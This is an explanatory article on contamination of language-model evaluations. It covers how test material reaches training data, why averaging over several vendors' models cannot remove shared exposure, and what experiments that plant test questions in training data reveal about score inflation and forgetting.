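# Prior knowledge from pretraining in language-model evaluations, and testing with models from several vendors

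## How a model can know a test before it is tested

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of existing text. Researchers test what these models can do, and how well the systems they build around them work, such as planning tools, game players and simulated markets. Few of these researchers trained the model they use. They pay a company for access or download a copy, and the company usually hasn't disclosed its training text. If that text contained the test, or a lot of writing about the test, a good result may come more from memory than from the ability or method under study. This problem is called contamination. It occurs when a model is exposed in training to material that bears on a test, so that its result no longer measures what the test's designers intended. A common precaution is to repeat the test with models from several companies.

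### Training, and models that belong to someone else

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any text, and its weights retain a good deal of what the training text contained, including spellings, facts, recipes and sometimes whole passages word for word. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant or agent through example answers, ratings of its replies and practice on set tasks. Test material can enter training at either stage.

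A model's vendor is the company or laboratory that trained it. Two models from one company count as one vendor because they tend to share data and methods, and they can behave very similarly. In the games studied in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), four leading Anthropic models cooperated at rates between 69.0 and 71.5 per cent, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated at rates between 1.5 and 6.3 per cent. A third-party model is one whose training the evaluator neither controls nor can inspect. This includes models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, because they come without their training text.

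Suppose, then, that a researcher builds a tool that plans quests in Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and craft them into other things. The tool sends a quest description to a vendor's model, gets back a list of steps and carries them out in the game. (*Automated Smoke Testing for Multi-ending Game Quests via Large Language Models* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool of this kind on eleven Minecraft quests and on other games.) One quest asks for an iron nugget, which requires an iron ingot, which the player can only get by smelting. The plan comes back correct the first time. The tool may be good at breaking a quest into steps, or the model may already have had the recipe, in which case almost any tool would have worked. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because people have written so much about the game. The data collected automatically from the internet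 for *MineDojo* (2022), a research platform built on Minecraft, included 7,000 wiki pages, 350,000 Reddit posts and 740,000 YouTube videos.

### Leaked items and familiar tasks

Contamination can be strict, as in item leakage, or looser, as in task familiarity. Item leakage means that the training data included the test's own questions, answers or hidden checks. Task familiarity means that the training data covered the game or kind of task through guides, rules, discussion or played examples, but didn't include the exact test items. The Minecraft researcher has an item leakage problem if the eleven quests and their solutions were on a public page when the vendor gathered its training text. The wiki alone, if it was in that text, is enough to create task familiarity.

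*BugCraft* (Yapağcı, Öztürk and Tüzün, 2025) raises both worries about its tool, which reads players' bug reports and tries to reproduce the crashes in Minecraft. The paper says the model probably saw a lot of Minecraft text in pretraining, because the game is popular and has an unusually detailed wiki, and that this could inflate the tool's results. The model might also have seen the final, corrected versions of the bug reports used as test cases. Testing on new bug reports would solve only the second problem.

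Some researchers use the word "contamination" more narrowly than others. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) defines it as leakage of evaluation data into training data, which covers only item leakage. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) lists "prior task understanding" among the things that improve results without counting as contamination. This narrower use is reasonable, since general knowledge of a task is a fair advantage, as it is for a chess player who has read about chess. But whether familiarity spoils a result depends on what the researcher wants to conclude from it.

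A game studio that only wants to know whether a planning tool works on Minecraft can welcome the model's familiarity with the game, because the tool will still have that knowledge when the studio uses it. But the same score is misleading as evidence that the model reasons well in unfamiliar worlds, or that the planning method is better than other methods. If the method is compared with a search algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the game, any advantage from the model's prior knowledge will be wrongly attributed to the method.

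Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Minecraft in *MineExplorer* to measure exploration in general, so a model's familiarity with the game was a problem. They gave a language model a reference sheet of Minecraft's rules and had it judge whether success at each task depended on rules that depart from common sense. They kept 1,497 of 3,382 tasks. This filter removes tasks that a newcomer could not reason out, but it leaves those that a newcomer could reason out and that guides also explain, so some familiarity must remain.

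Prior knowledge of a test does the most harm when a model is used in place of human subjects. *Machine Spirits* (2026) repeats, with language models, a market experiment published in 2008, and reports that most of the frontier or near-frontier models it tested show some evidence of knowing the original. It concludes that this knowledge does not drive the models' core behaviour. But OpenAI's o3 reproduces the human results and shows signs of having been exposed to them, and the paper accepts that this undermines o3 as a substitute for human subjects.

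### How test material reaches the training data

Tests reach training data mainly through web crawls, in which a program follows links and saves what it finds. The program does not distinguish tests from other pages. Ravaut and colleagues recount an inspection of C4, a widely used cleaned-up crawl. The share of a test collection's material found in C4 ranged from under 2 per cent to over 50 per cent, depending on the collection.

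Code repositories are a second source. Researchers publish their tests alongside their software, usually on GitHub, so that others can reproduce their work, and vendors train models on public code. According to Ravaut and colleagues, material from two standard programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP, appears in The Pile, a public text collection, and even more of it appears in The Stack, a collection of source code. MineExplorer's tasks are also on GitHub, where future crawlers can collect them.

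Test items also spread when people quote them. A paper prints its prompts in an appendix, a critic reprints them, and people discuss the answers on a forum. Minecraft's public bug tracker, the source of BugCraft's test cases, holds more than 450,000 reports, many with comments that supply steps missing from the original report.

The last route is the evaluator's own testing. Testing a model on a vendor's service means sending the vendor the test, and a vendor that keeps users' prompts may train later models on them. Cheng and colleagues discuss this as indirect contamination, which arises from people's interactions with a model even when nobody put the test set into the training data. A researcher who spends a month tuning the quest planner against such a service has sent the vendor every quest many times. Running a downloaded model on one's own machine closes this route but not the others.

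The obvious defence is a fresh task, one the model cannot have seen because it was kept private or written after the model's training data were collected. A task stops being fresh once it is published, and sometimes once it is used.

### Why an outside evaluator cannot check

In principle the check is simple. Tong, Sun and Nguyen (2026), in *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models*, define it for a model M and a test item x. Let f(M, x) equal 1 if M's pretraining data contain some passage that matches x under a chosen matching rule, and 0 if they contain none. The exposure of a whole test D is then the average over its items:

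exposure(D, M) = (sum of f(M, x) over all x in D) / (number of items in D)

If three of the eleven Minecraft quests were in the pretraining data, exposure f is 3/11, or about 0.27. This definition captures only item leakage, so a model could have learned the entire Minecraft wiki and still have an exposure of zero, since no wiki page matches a quest description. Nobody can compute f without the pretraining data.

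The first people to worry about this in large language models were the developers, who had the training data. OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 found that, on average, 3.2 per cent of the eight-word sequences in common test sets also occurred in the training text. Its GPT-3 report, a year later, found that some older tests built from Wikipedia were almost entirely in the training data. Vendors have since become more secretive. Ravaut and colleagues note that GPT-4 and Claude 3 came with no information about their training sets, and Tong and colleagues treat it as normal that outsiders can query a model but can't see its training data.

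Evaluators can have three levels of access to the model itself. White-box access provides the weights, gray-box access provides only the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of its output, and black-box access provides only the finished text. Most commercial services offer only black-box access. Methods exist for inferring leakage at each level, but they rely on indirect evidence.

The model under test may also change. Ravaut and colleagues describe a case from ChatGPT's first months, when the version of 30 January 2023 scored 12.5 points higher on a 2016 language test than the version released two months earlier. Users saw the same name for both versions, and an outsider could not tell whether the model had become better at the task or had been trained on the test in between. Vendors also withdraw models. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a safety test based on game theory, covered fifteen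 models, but vendors had withdrawn two of them, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, by the time of a further run.

### Higher, lower, or just different

Contamination often raises scores, and the part of a score that is due to it is called score inflation. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough sense of how much a planner can depend on memory. Lee, Kim and colleagues started an agent with a small Qwen model's beliefs about which items Minecraft requires for making others, along with human-written plans for three goals. They then measured the share of 67 goal items for which the agent ended up with exactly the right requirements. A version that could not correct its beliefs scored 0.46 under the real rules and 0.13 when the required items were altered. The agent plainly did much better under the rules its model had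 encountered before, but the gap is not a clean measure of inflation, because under altered rules the old beliefs stop helping and start to mislead.

Prior knowledge can also lower a score. BugCraft's planner, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, produced faulty plans for 29 of 86 reproducible Minecraft crashes, and 14 of the 29 contained commands that the game could not parse. Yapağcı and colleagues trace many of these to command syntax from older versions of the game, which the model had learned in pretraining and kept using even though BugCraft gave it wiki pages on commands and on the relevant version. A model with no prior knowledge of Minecraft would have had less to unlearn, but it would surely have failed in other ways.

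Where a test has no right answer, prior knowledge cannot raise or lower a score, so its effect is harder to notice. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) used a version in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, yet both players do better if neither defects than if both do. Three of the four models in the study, Llama-3-70B and two larger Qwen models, cooperated in every round when they had to name their move without reasoning first. When the researchers relabelled the moves Circle and Square but kept the incentives the same, cooperation fell to 52, 47 and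 36 per cent.

Removing the name of the game had made little difference to these three models; the effect came from the words for the moves. So this may be less a memory of the prisoner's dilemma than an association with the word "cooperate". Either way, the models had it before the test, and Lekeas and Stamatopoulos place its origin before instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. It would have been wrong to take the first result as a measure of how the models weigh payoffs.

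The Circle-and-Square game is a disguised version, meaning that it has the same underlying structure as the original but different names, story or presentation. Some researchers disguise a game from the outset. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) never name the game or mention a prison, and offer a choice between blue and yellow. It is unclear how well this hides the game, since *GT-HarmBench* found that frontier models are good at identifying the type of game they face.

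### The remedy, and the question it raises

An evaluator who cannot inspect any vendor's training data can still test with models from more than one vendor. Cai and colleagues ran their quest tool with models from several vendors "to reduce dependence on any single source of prior knowledge". This helps if one company's training data included the quest solutions and another's did not, because a tool that succeeds with both companies' models did not depend on the leaked solutions.

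That argument covers vendor-specific exposure, meaning prior knowledge that only one vendor's models have. *Machine Spirits* offers a possible example. Google's Gemini 3 Flash showed signs of prior knowledge of the 2008 experiment and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B showed none, although the smaller Qwen model may have been trained on the paper and retained too little of it to show. Adding vendors does not remove shared exposure, which is prior knowledge that models from all the chosen vendors have, usually because the material is on the public web. The Minecraft wiki, for example, is equally open to every company's crawler. Error correlation, the degree to which two models make errors on the same items, is one clue to how independent they are, but it can miss shared exposure because two models that have both learned the right answers make no errors on those items.

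A model's prior knowledge of a test can make the result harder to interpret. Ashery and colleagues reported that groups of language models develop social conventions on their own. The models meet in pairs and earn points for picking the same symbol, and in time the whole group settles on one. The result held for Llama models from Meta and for Claude from Anthropic. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) disputed Ashery and colleagues' conclusion in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. They showed fourteen models from six companies the rules without naming the game, and asked what the set-up brought to mind. Most of the models identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat the choice. Many also predicted that the group would converge.

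Ashery and colleagues had argued in advance that knowledge of the game could not help, because the symbols are interchangeable and nothing marks one of them as correct. But a model can do without knowing which symbol will win if it knows the rule of sticking with what worked, which is in any textbook on the subject. Barrie and Törnberg have shown that agreement between Llama and Claude cannot settle whether the conventions came from training text, because two vendors' models would agree in the same way if both had learned from the same books. Their work does not prove that the conventions did come from training text, since a model may recognise a game when asked about it without using that knowledge while playing.

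## What exposure does to a score, and what adding vendors can change

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) explains when a single model's score is valid. It addresses economists who use a model to predict outcomes from texts, such as whether a bill will pass Congress, given only its description. The paper assumes nothing about how the model works. The score's validity depends on how the researcher chose the test texts and on how that choice relates to the texts in the training data.

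### The condition for a valid score

Let r be a text, such as a quest description in the Minecraft example. D_r equals 1 if the researcher includes r in the test and 0 otherwise. T records which texts are in the training data, and t is the actual record, which the researcher cannot see. The model's loss on r, written L_r, measures how bad its answer is. For the quest planner it can simply be 1 for a failed plan and 0 for a correct one. Lemma 1 of Ludwig and colleagues then reads, in slightly simplified notation:

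E[Σ D_r L_r] = E[Σ D_r L_r | T = t] − E[Σ D_r w_r L_r]

with w_r = P(T_r = t_r | D_r = 1) / P(T_r = t_r) − 1

E means the expected value, P a probability, and Σ a sum over all the texts the researcher could have chosen. The left-hand side is the loss the researcher wants to know, which is the model's expected loss on the whole population of texts of interest. It equals the first term on the right, the loss a large test will measure given the training data the vendor actually used, minus a leakage term.

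The weight w_r in the leakage term measures how much the researcher's choice of r reveals about whether r was in the training data. If the choice reveals nothing, w_r is zero. If the researcher tends to pick texts that vendors also train on, w_r is positive for texts in the training data and negative for the rest. The lemma assumes that each text enters the test and the training data independently of the other texts, and that the expected size of the test does not depend on the training data. The second assumption makes the weights balance out, so a model with the same loss on every text has a leakage term of zero.

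In an invented example of the lemma, 50 of 100 Minecraft quests are in a vendor's training data. The researcher prefers well-known quests, and includes each of those 50 with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The test then has 20 quests on average, 15 seen and 5 unseen. If the model fails on 10 per cent of seen quests and 50 per cent of unseen ones, the test will show 4 failures in 20, or 20 per cent, whereas the failure rate over all 100 quests is 30 per cent. The weights are +0.5 for seen quests and −0.5 for unseen ones, which makes the leakage term −2 failures per 20 quests. Subtracting −2 from 4 gives 6 in 20, the correct 30 per cent. The leakage term is negative when a model does better on texts it has seen, and the measured loss is then too low.

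Ludwig and colleagues liken the leakage term to omitted-variable bias, a standard problem in statistics. Suppose someone compares the exam results of pupils with and without private tutors and ignores family income. Richer families hire more tutors, and their children may do better for other reasons, so the comparison can overstate the effect of tutoring. Leaving out income biases the comparison only if income is related to both tutoring and results. In a model test, the omitted variable is whether a text was in the training data. It distorts the score if it is related to both the researcher's choice of texts and the model's success on them.

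The score is valid if and only if the leakage term is zero. Researchers can sometimes ensure this by testing a model with fixed, downloadable weights on texts published after the weights were released, by using confidential documents that never entered any public collection, or by drawing texts at random from a complete, known collection, because a random draw is unrelated to what the vendor trained on. Ludwig and colleagues found signs that OpenAI's GPT-4o had memorised some bills and news headlines. They warn that the publication-date method can't be used with closed models, because vendors disclose neither the training data nor every later change.

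A random draw does not remove the effect of exposure. In the invented case, it would give the correct failure rate for all 100 quests, 30 per cent, but half of those quests are in the training data, and the model fails half the time on quests it has never seen. A researcher who wants to know how well the model plans unseen quests needs fresh tasks rather than a random sample of old ones. Even fresh tasks do not remove task familiarity, because T records only whether the exact text was in the training data.

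The lemma applies to each vendor's model separately. Each vendor has its own training data and so its own leakage term, but the researcher uses the same texts for all of them. If the researcher picked well-known quests and every vendor's crawler collected well-known pages, the leakage terms will probably all be negative, so they won't cancel out when averaged.

### A score in four parts

A simple model shows what averaging over vendors can and cannot remove. It divides the score of each vendor's model into four parts:

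score = true ability + shared exposure + vendor-specific exposure + noise

True ability is the score the model would get without contamination. The two exposure terms are the points it gains from prior knowledge, and noise is chance variation, such as randomness in the model's output. The invented numbers below leave out noise for now.

| | True ability | Shared exposure | Vendor-specific exposure | Score |
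|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 60 | 8 | 0 | 68 |
| Vendor B | 60 | 8 | 2 | 70 |
| Vendor C | 60 | 8 | 14 | 82 |

The average score is 73.3, which is 13.3 points too high. Even the lowest score is 8 points too high.

Using three vendors still helped. Testing only vendor C's model would have given a score 22 points too high. With three vendors, C's private advantage of 14 points adds only 4.7 points to the average, and with ten it would add 1.4. More vendors also reduce noise. If chance typically moves a score by 3 points, it typically moves the average of nine independent scores by only 1 point. But the shared 8 points are in every score, so adding vendors doesn't remove them from the average. Vendor-specific exposure doesn't average out to zero either if it mostly raises scores. As vendors are added, its effect on the average approaches the typical effect across the industry.

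Using the lowest score instead of the average removes most of the effect of vendor-specific exposure if at least one vendor has little of it, but the lowest score also falls by chance as the number of models grows. If nine models were equally able and equally exposed, and their scores had normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest score would on average be about 4.5 points below their shared expected score. Noise alone would bring it closer to the true score of 60, even though that model was as exposed as the rest.

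The scores alone are not enough to work out the effect of shared exposure, because the table would show the same 68, 70 and 82 if true ability were 68 and shared exposure were zero. A fourth vendor would add another score, but also another unknown amount of vendor-specific exposure. Real models also differ in ability, so vendor C's 82 might come from a better model. Separating ability from shared exposure requires a different kind of measurement, such as the same models' scores on a disguised version of the test.

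Adding the parts together is a simplification, because the gain from exposure depends on how well a model would have done without it. Suppose the shared 8 points arise because every model has memorised a fifth of the test items. A model that would otherwise get 60 per cent right gains only on the 40 per cent it would have missed, and a fifth of that is 8 points. A weaker model that would otherwise get 30 per cent right gains 14 points, so the gap between the two shrinks from 30 points to 24. Exposure can also lower scores, and would do so for every vendor's models if their training data all contained the outdated Minecraft commands that hampered BugCraft's planner.

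Many researchers care less about a score than about the difference between two methods run on the same model. Exposure cancels out of that difference if both methods benefit from it equally. But one method may draw more on the model's prior knowledge, for example by prompting it to recall relevant facts before it plans. Suppose two methods are equally good on unfamiliar tasks, but with every vendor's model, one gains 8 points from prior knowledge and the other gains 3. The first method will then appear 5 points better with every model, so replicating the result across vendors would not show that it is better on unfamiliar tasks.

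### What agreement and disagreement can show

A second invented example shows how much a researcher can learn when models from several vendors agree. Suppose there is a probability of 0.2 that a common source, such as a public page of quest solutions, has contaminated every vendor's models. If it has not, each vendor's models have picked up the solutions in some other way with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The probability that all the chosen models are contaminated is then:

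- one vendor: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28
- two vendors: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208
- three vendors: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1³ ≈ 0.201

The probability that every model is contaminated never falls below 0.2, however many vendors the researcher adds, and adding the second vendor achieves nearly all of the possible reduction. Someone who knew only that each model had a 0.28 chance of being contaminated, and treated the vendors as independent, would calculate the chance that all three were contaminated as 0.28³, or about 0.022, which is roughly nine times too low. But the chance that at least one model is contaminated rises from 0.28 with one vendor to about 0.42 with three.

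Suppose that the quest planner either works, and succeeds with every model, or does not work, and succeeds only with contaminated models. The researcher initially considers the two equally likely. Success with one vendor's model raises the probability that the planner works to 78 per cent. Success with three vendors' models raises it to 83 per cent, and success with a thousand would not raise it further. A researcher who wrongly assumed that contamination was independent across vendors would put the probability at 98 per cent after three successes.

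Agreement between models from different vendors is therefore good evidence that a result isn't due to one company's data, but it barely helps rule out data that all the vendors have.

Disagreement between models is harder to interpret. In the planner example, a single failure would show that the planner does not work and that no common source has leaked the solutions, because contamination in that example guarantees success. In practice, contamination usually just makes success more likely, and models can disagree while sharing a great deal, as the models that scored 68, 70 and 82 do. A gap between vendors means that their models differ in some way, which might be exposure, ability, post-training or how they respond to a prompt's format, but it does not show which score is closest to the truth.

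Models from the same vendor can also disagree. Ludwig and colleagues had five OpenAI models label financial headlines as good, bad or neutral news, using nine prompts for each model, and then related the labels to later stock returns. The size and even the direction of the estimated relationship changed with the model and prompt. Polling more models would have shown the disagreement again without resolving it. To correct for labelling errors, Ludwig and colleagues propose having people label a small sample, measuring the models' errors on it and adjusting the estimate accordingly.

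### The effective number of models

Noise is the part of a score that more models can reduce. They reduce it by less than their number suggests if they tend to err together. Suppose each of k models has noise with variance s², and the correlation between the noise of any two models is r. (If pairs differ, r is the average over all pairs.) The variance of the average score is:

(k s² + k(k − 1) r s²) / k² = s² (1 + (k − 1) r) / k

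The average of n fully independent models has variance s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of models:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

The formula predates language models. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by Broomell and Budescu, takes it from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which calculates how many independent experts a group of correlated experts is equivalent to. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) credits it to the survey statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to language models. As k grows, n approaches but never exceeds 1/r.

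| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 5 | 2.5 |

The higher correlation in the table is realistic: Kohli's nine models, from seven vendors, counted as about two.

The formula covers noise but not bias, because it compares variances and a constant error has no variance. Broomell and Budescu note that their model of correlated experts assumes unbiased experts, an assumption that shared exposure breaks. With 8 points of shared exposure, no vendor-specific exposure and 5 points of noise, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 9.4 points for one model. It falls to 8.5 for three fully independent models and approaches 8 as more are added.

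A low error correlation can therefore be falsely reassuring. Researchers usually calculate r from which test items each model gets wrong. In the earlier example, the models have memorised a fifth of the items and get 60 per cent of the rest right. If their errors on the rest are independent, each model errs on 32 per cent of all items, and any two both err on 12.8 per cent, compared with 10.2 per cent under complete independence. The correlation is only 0.12, so three such models count as 2.4 independent ones under the formula, even though each model's score is 8 points too high.

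### Independent programs that failed together

Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, at least two fail together on only about three inputs in a million. The Airbus A310 applied a related idea, using two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps and comparing their outputs.

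Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, but they could consult any reference book. Knight and Leveson saw no harm in two students using the same book, because separate companies would do so too. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

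Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. Using programs from two universities did not prevent shared failures, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both.

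Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' mathematics rather than to the specification.

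The experiment covered one fairly small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every program. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

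Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why keeping programmers apart is not enough. Some inputs are harder than others, for everyone. Let h(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programs written separately by randomly chosen programmers both fail on x with probability h(x)². Over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, this gives:

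P(both fail) = average of h² = (average of h)² + variance of h

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on a random input would be the square of the average failure probability. The actual probability is higher by the variance in failure probability across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic case the programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25.

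The gap looks trivial, but it grows with the number of versions. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000, and the goal is fewer than one failure in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes seventeen. And if there are inputs that more than half of all programmers get wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority on those inputs more likely, so the system's failure rate can't fall below a certain level no matter how many versions are added.

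The earlier contamination example uses the same mathematics, with the probability that a vendor's model has seen a task in place of the share of programmers who fail on an input. That probability is 1 for the 20% of cases with a common source and 0.1 for the rest. Its average, 0.28, is the probability that one vendor's model has seen the task, and the average of its square, 0.208, is the probability that two vendors' models both have. Tasks that every vendor's models have seen correspond to inputs that nearly every programmer gets wrong.

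In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification and models from several vendors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Forty-eight programs passed the 200-case test. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, against about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and the shared specification among the things that could make the agents' programs alike.

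They also tested majority voting with every possible group of three programs. Voting cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. Most of the reduction came from the worst programs. One program failed 10,469 times alone, but no group of three failed more than 419 times. At the 95th percentile, where shared faults dominated, voting reduced the count only from 429 to 419.

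## Experiments that plant test questions in training data

An outside evaluator cannot look up what is in a vendor's training data, but researchers who train their own model can decide what goes in. In a planting experiment, they add test questions and answers to the training text a known number of times, then compare the model's score with that of a clean twin, a model trained the same way without the questions. Some researchers instead plant a random subset of the questions and compare the same model's scores on the planted and held-out ones. In both cases, the difference is score inflation. The researchers know the leak caused it because they changed nothing else, so planting shows the cause and size of the inflation more directly than any other design.

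These experiments measure training text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The amount of text matters as much as the size of the model, and researchers often compare it with the Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model. Under this rule, training is most efficient at about 20 tokens per parameter (another word for a weight). Many recent models are trained on far more.

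### Dose and response

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) planted the MATH test set, 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, in training data. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters and increased the number of copies in steps from 0 to 3,162. The copies replaced ordinary web text, so a contaminated model got no more training than an uncontaminated model of the same size. Each model then wrote out solutions, and a program checked the final answers.

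With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as clean ones. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to nearly the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

A model writes a solution one token at a time, and a single wrong token can ruin the rest, which helps explain the jump. If a memorised solution is 200 tokens long, a model that gets each token right 99 per cent of the time will reproduce the whole solution in 13 per cent of attempts. At 99.9 per cent, it will succeed in 82 per cent. Memory can therefore build up over many copies with little effect on the score, until a small further improvement raises the score sharply.

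Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the models' loss on the correct solutions, which falls as a model gives those solutions more probability. Even a single copy lowered it. Almost all the contaminated models had a lower loss than the researchers' fitted curves predict for a clean model with unlimited training. That prediction extrapolates a long way from five small models, but the results show that a leak can lower the loss before it changes the score.

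The high scores came from memorised wording. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, none of the models compared, which had trained on up to 316 copies, solved more than 0.04 per cent of them. But clean models of this size can barely do competition mathematics, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would learn a method from leaked solutions. The doses were also very large. By the Chinchilla rule, 100 copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2 per cent of the largest model's.

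Scores on multiple-choice tests rise with much less exposure to the test questions, because the model only has to give the right option more probability than the others. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) mixed questions from seven such tests and planted separate groups of them between 4 and 144 times. They held out 10,000 questions and removed near-duplicates so that a planted question would not reveal the answer to a held-out one. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text.

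| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

With four copies of the test questions in its training data, the 350-million-parameter model scored higher than a model more than four times its size that was trained without them. With 144 copies, all four models scored about the same, so the test no longer distinguished between them.

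Bordt and colleagues then varied model size and the amount of training text separately. When every model was trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of each test question raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. When they trained the smallest model on more text, the effect of twelve copies shrank from 18 points at 2 times the Chinchilla amount to nothing measurable at 15 times.

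Both patterns hold in larger models. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens and planted test questions up to 256 times. The same number of copies left a weaker memory when there was more training text, and a stronger one when the model was larger. With 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the tests. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) planted translation tests in the training data of models of the same two sizes. Score inflation was 2.5 times larger in the bigger model, and reached 30 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to a reference translation.

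### Forgetting

More training text dilutes leaked test questions and gives the model time to forget them. Bordt and colleagues planted questions during one early stretch of a small model's training, between one and two times the Chinchilla amount, and then continued with clean text. The advantage on the planted questions peaked at the end of that stretch and then faded, which the researchers call forgetting. After one more Chinchilla amount of clean text, planting questions still raised accuracy, however many times they had been repeated. After five, the model did no better on planted questions than on held-out ones, even when the planted questions had appeared 144 times.

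The clean text has to be new. When the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead, the effect of the leak levelled off above zero. Another cause of forgetting is weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all of a model's weights slightly at every step. If γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the weight decay, the share of an update that survives n later steps is:

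share left = (1 − γλ)ⁿ

(This assumes a constant learning rate; otherwise each step has its own factor.) With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5 per cent is left after 100,000 steps. Forgetting was faster than this in Bordt and colleagues' experiments, and it also happened without weight decay. They estimate from the training settings of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, that it has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training text. They did not test this on the model, and early text can still influence it indirectly through what it learned afterwards.

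Researchers tested forgetting in OLMo-7B, a fully open model with 7 billion parameters. They took a partly trained version and added the questions from four tests to its training data, four times each, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13 per cent of the remaining training, 87 per cent of the gain had disappeared. Comparison with a 1-billion-parameter version suggests that a model with 5.9 times as many parameters needs about 5.9 times as much text to forget the same material.

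Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated the main finding in *Train Once, Answer All*. To save money, they ran ten planting experiments in a single training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using seven times the Chinchilla amount of text. The other experiments planted material such as invented facts and hidden trigger phrases. Scores rose about 1 point on test questions planted 4 times throughout training and 19 points on those planted 144 times. When questions were planted only in an early stretch of training, most of the effect later faded. A significant effect remained at 144 copies, however, so "completely forgotten" may be too strong for questions repeated that often.

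Experiments that share a training run might interfere with each other. To check, Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a half-finished model on the material for one experiment and measured the results of the others, which did not change significantly. When they ran the same check on standard tests, they did find significant effects. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on its harder companion, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points, so a leaked test can inflate scores on another test that did not leak.

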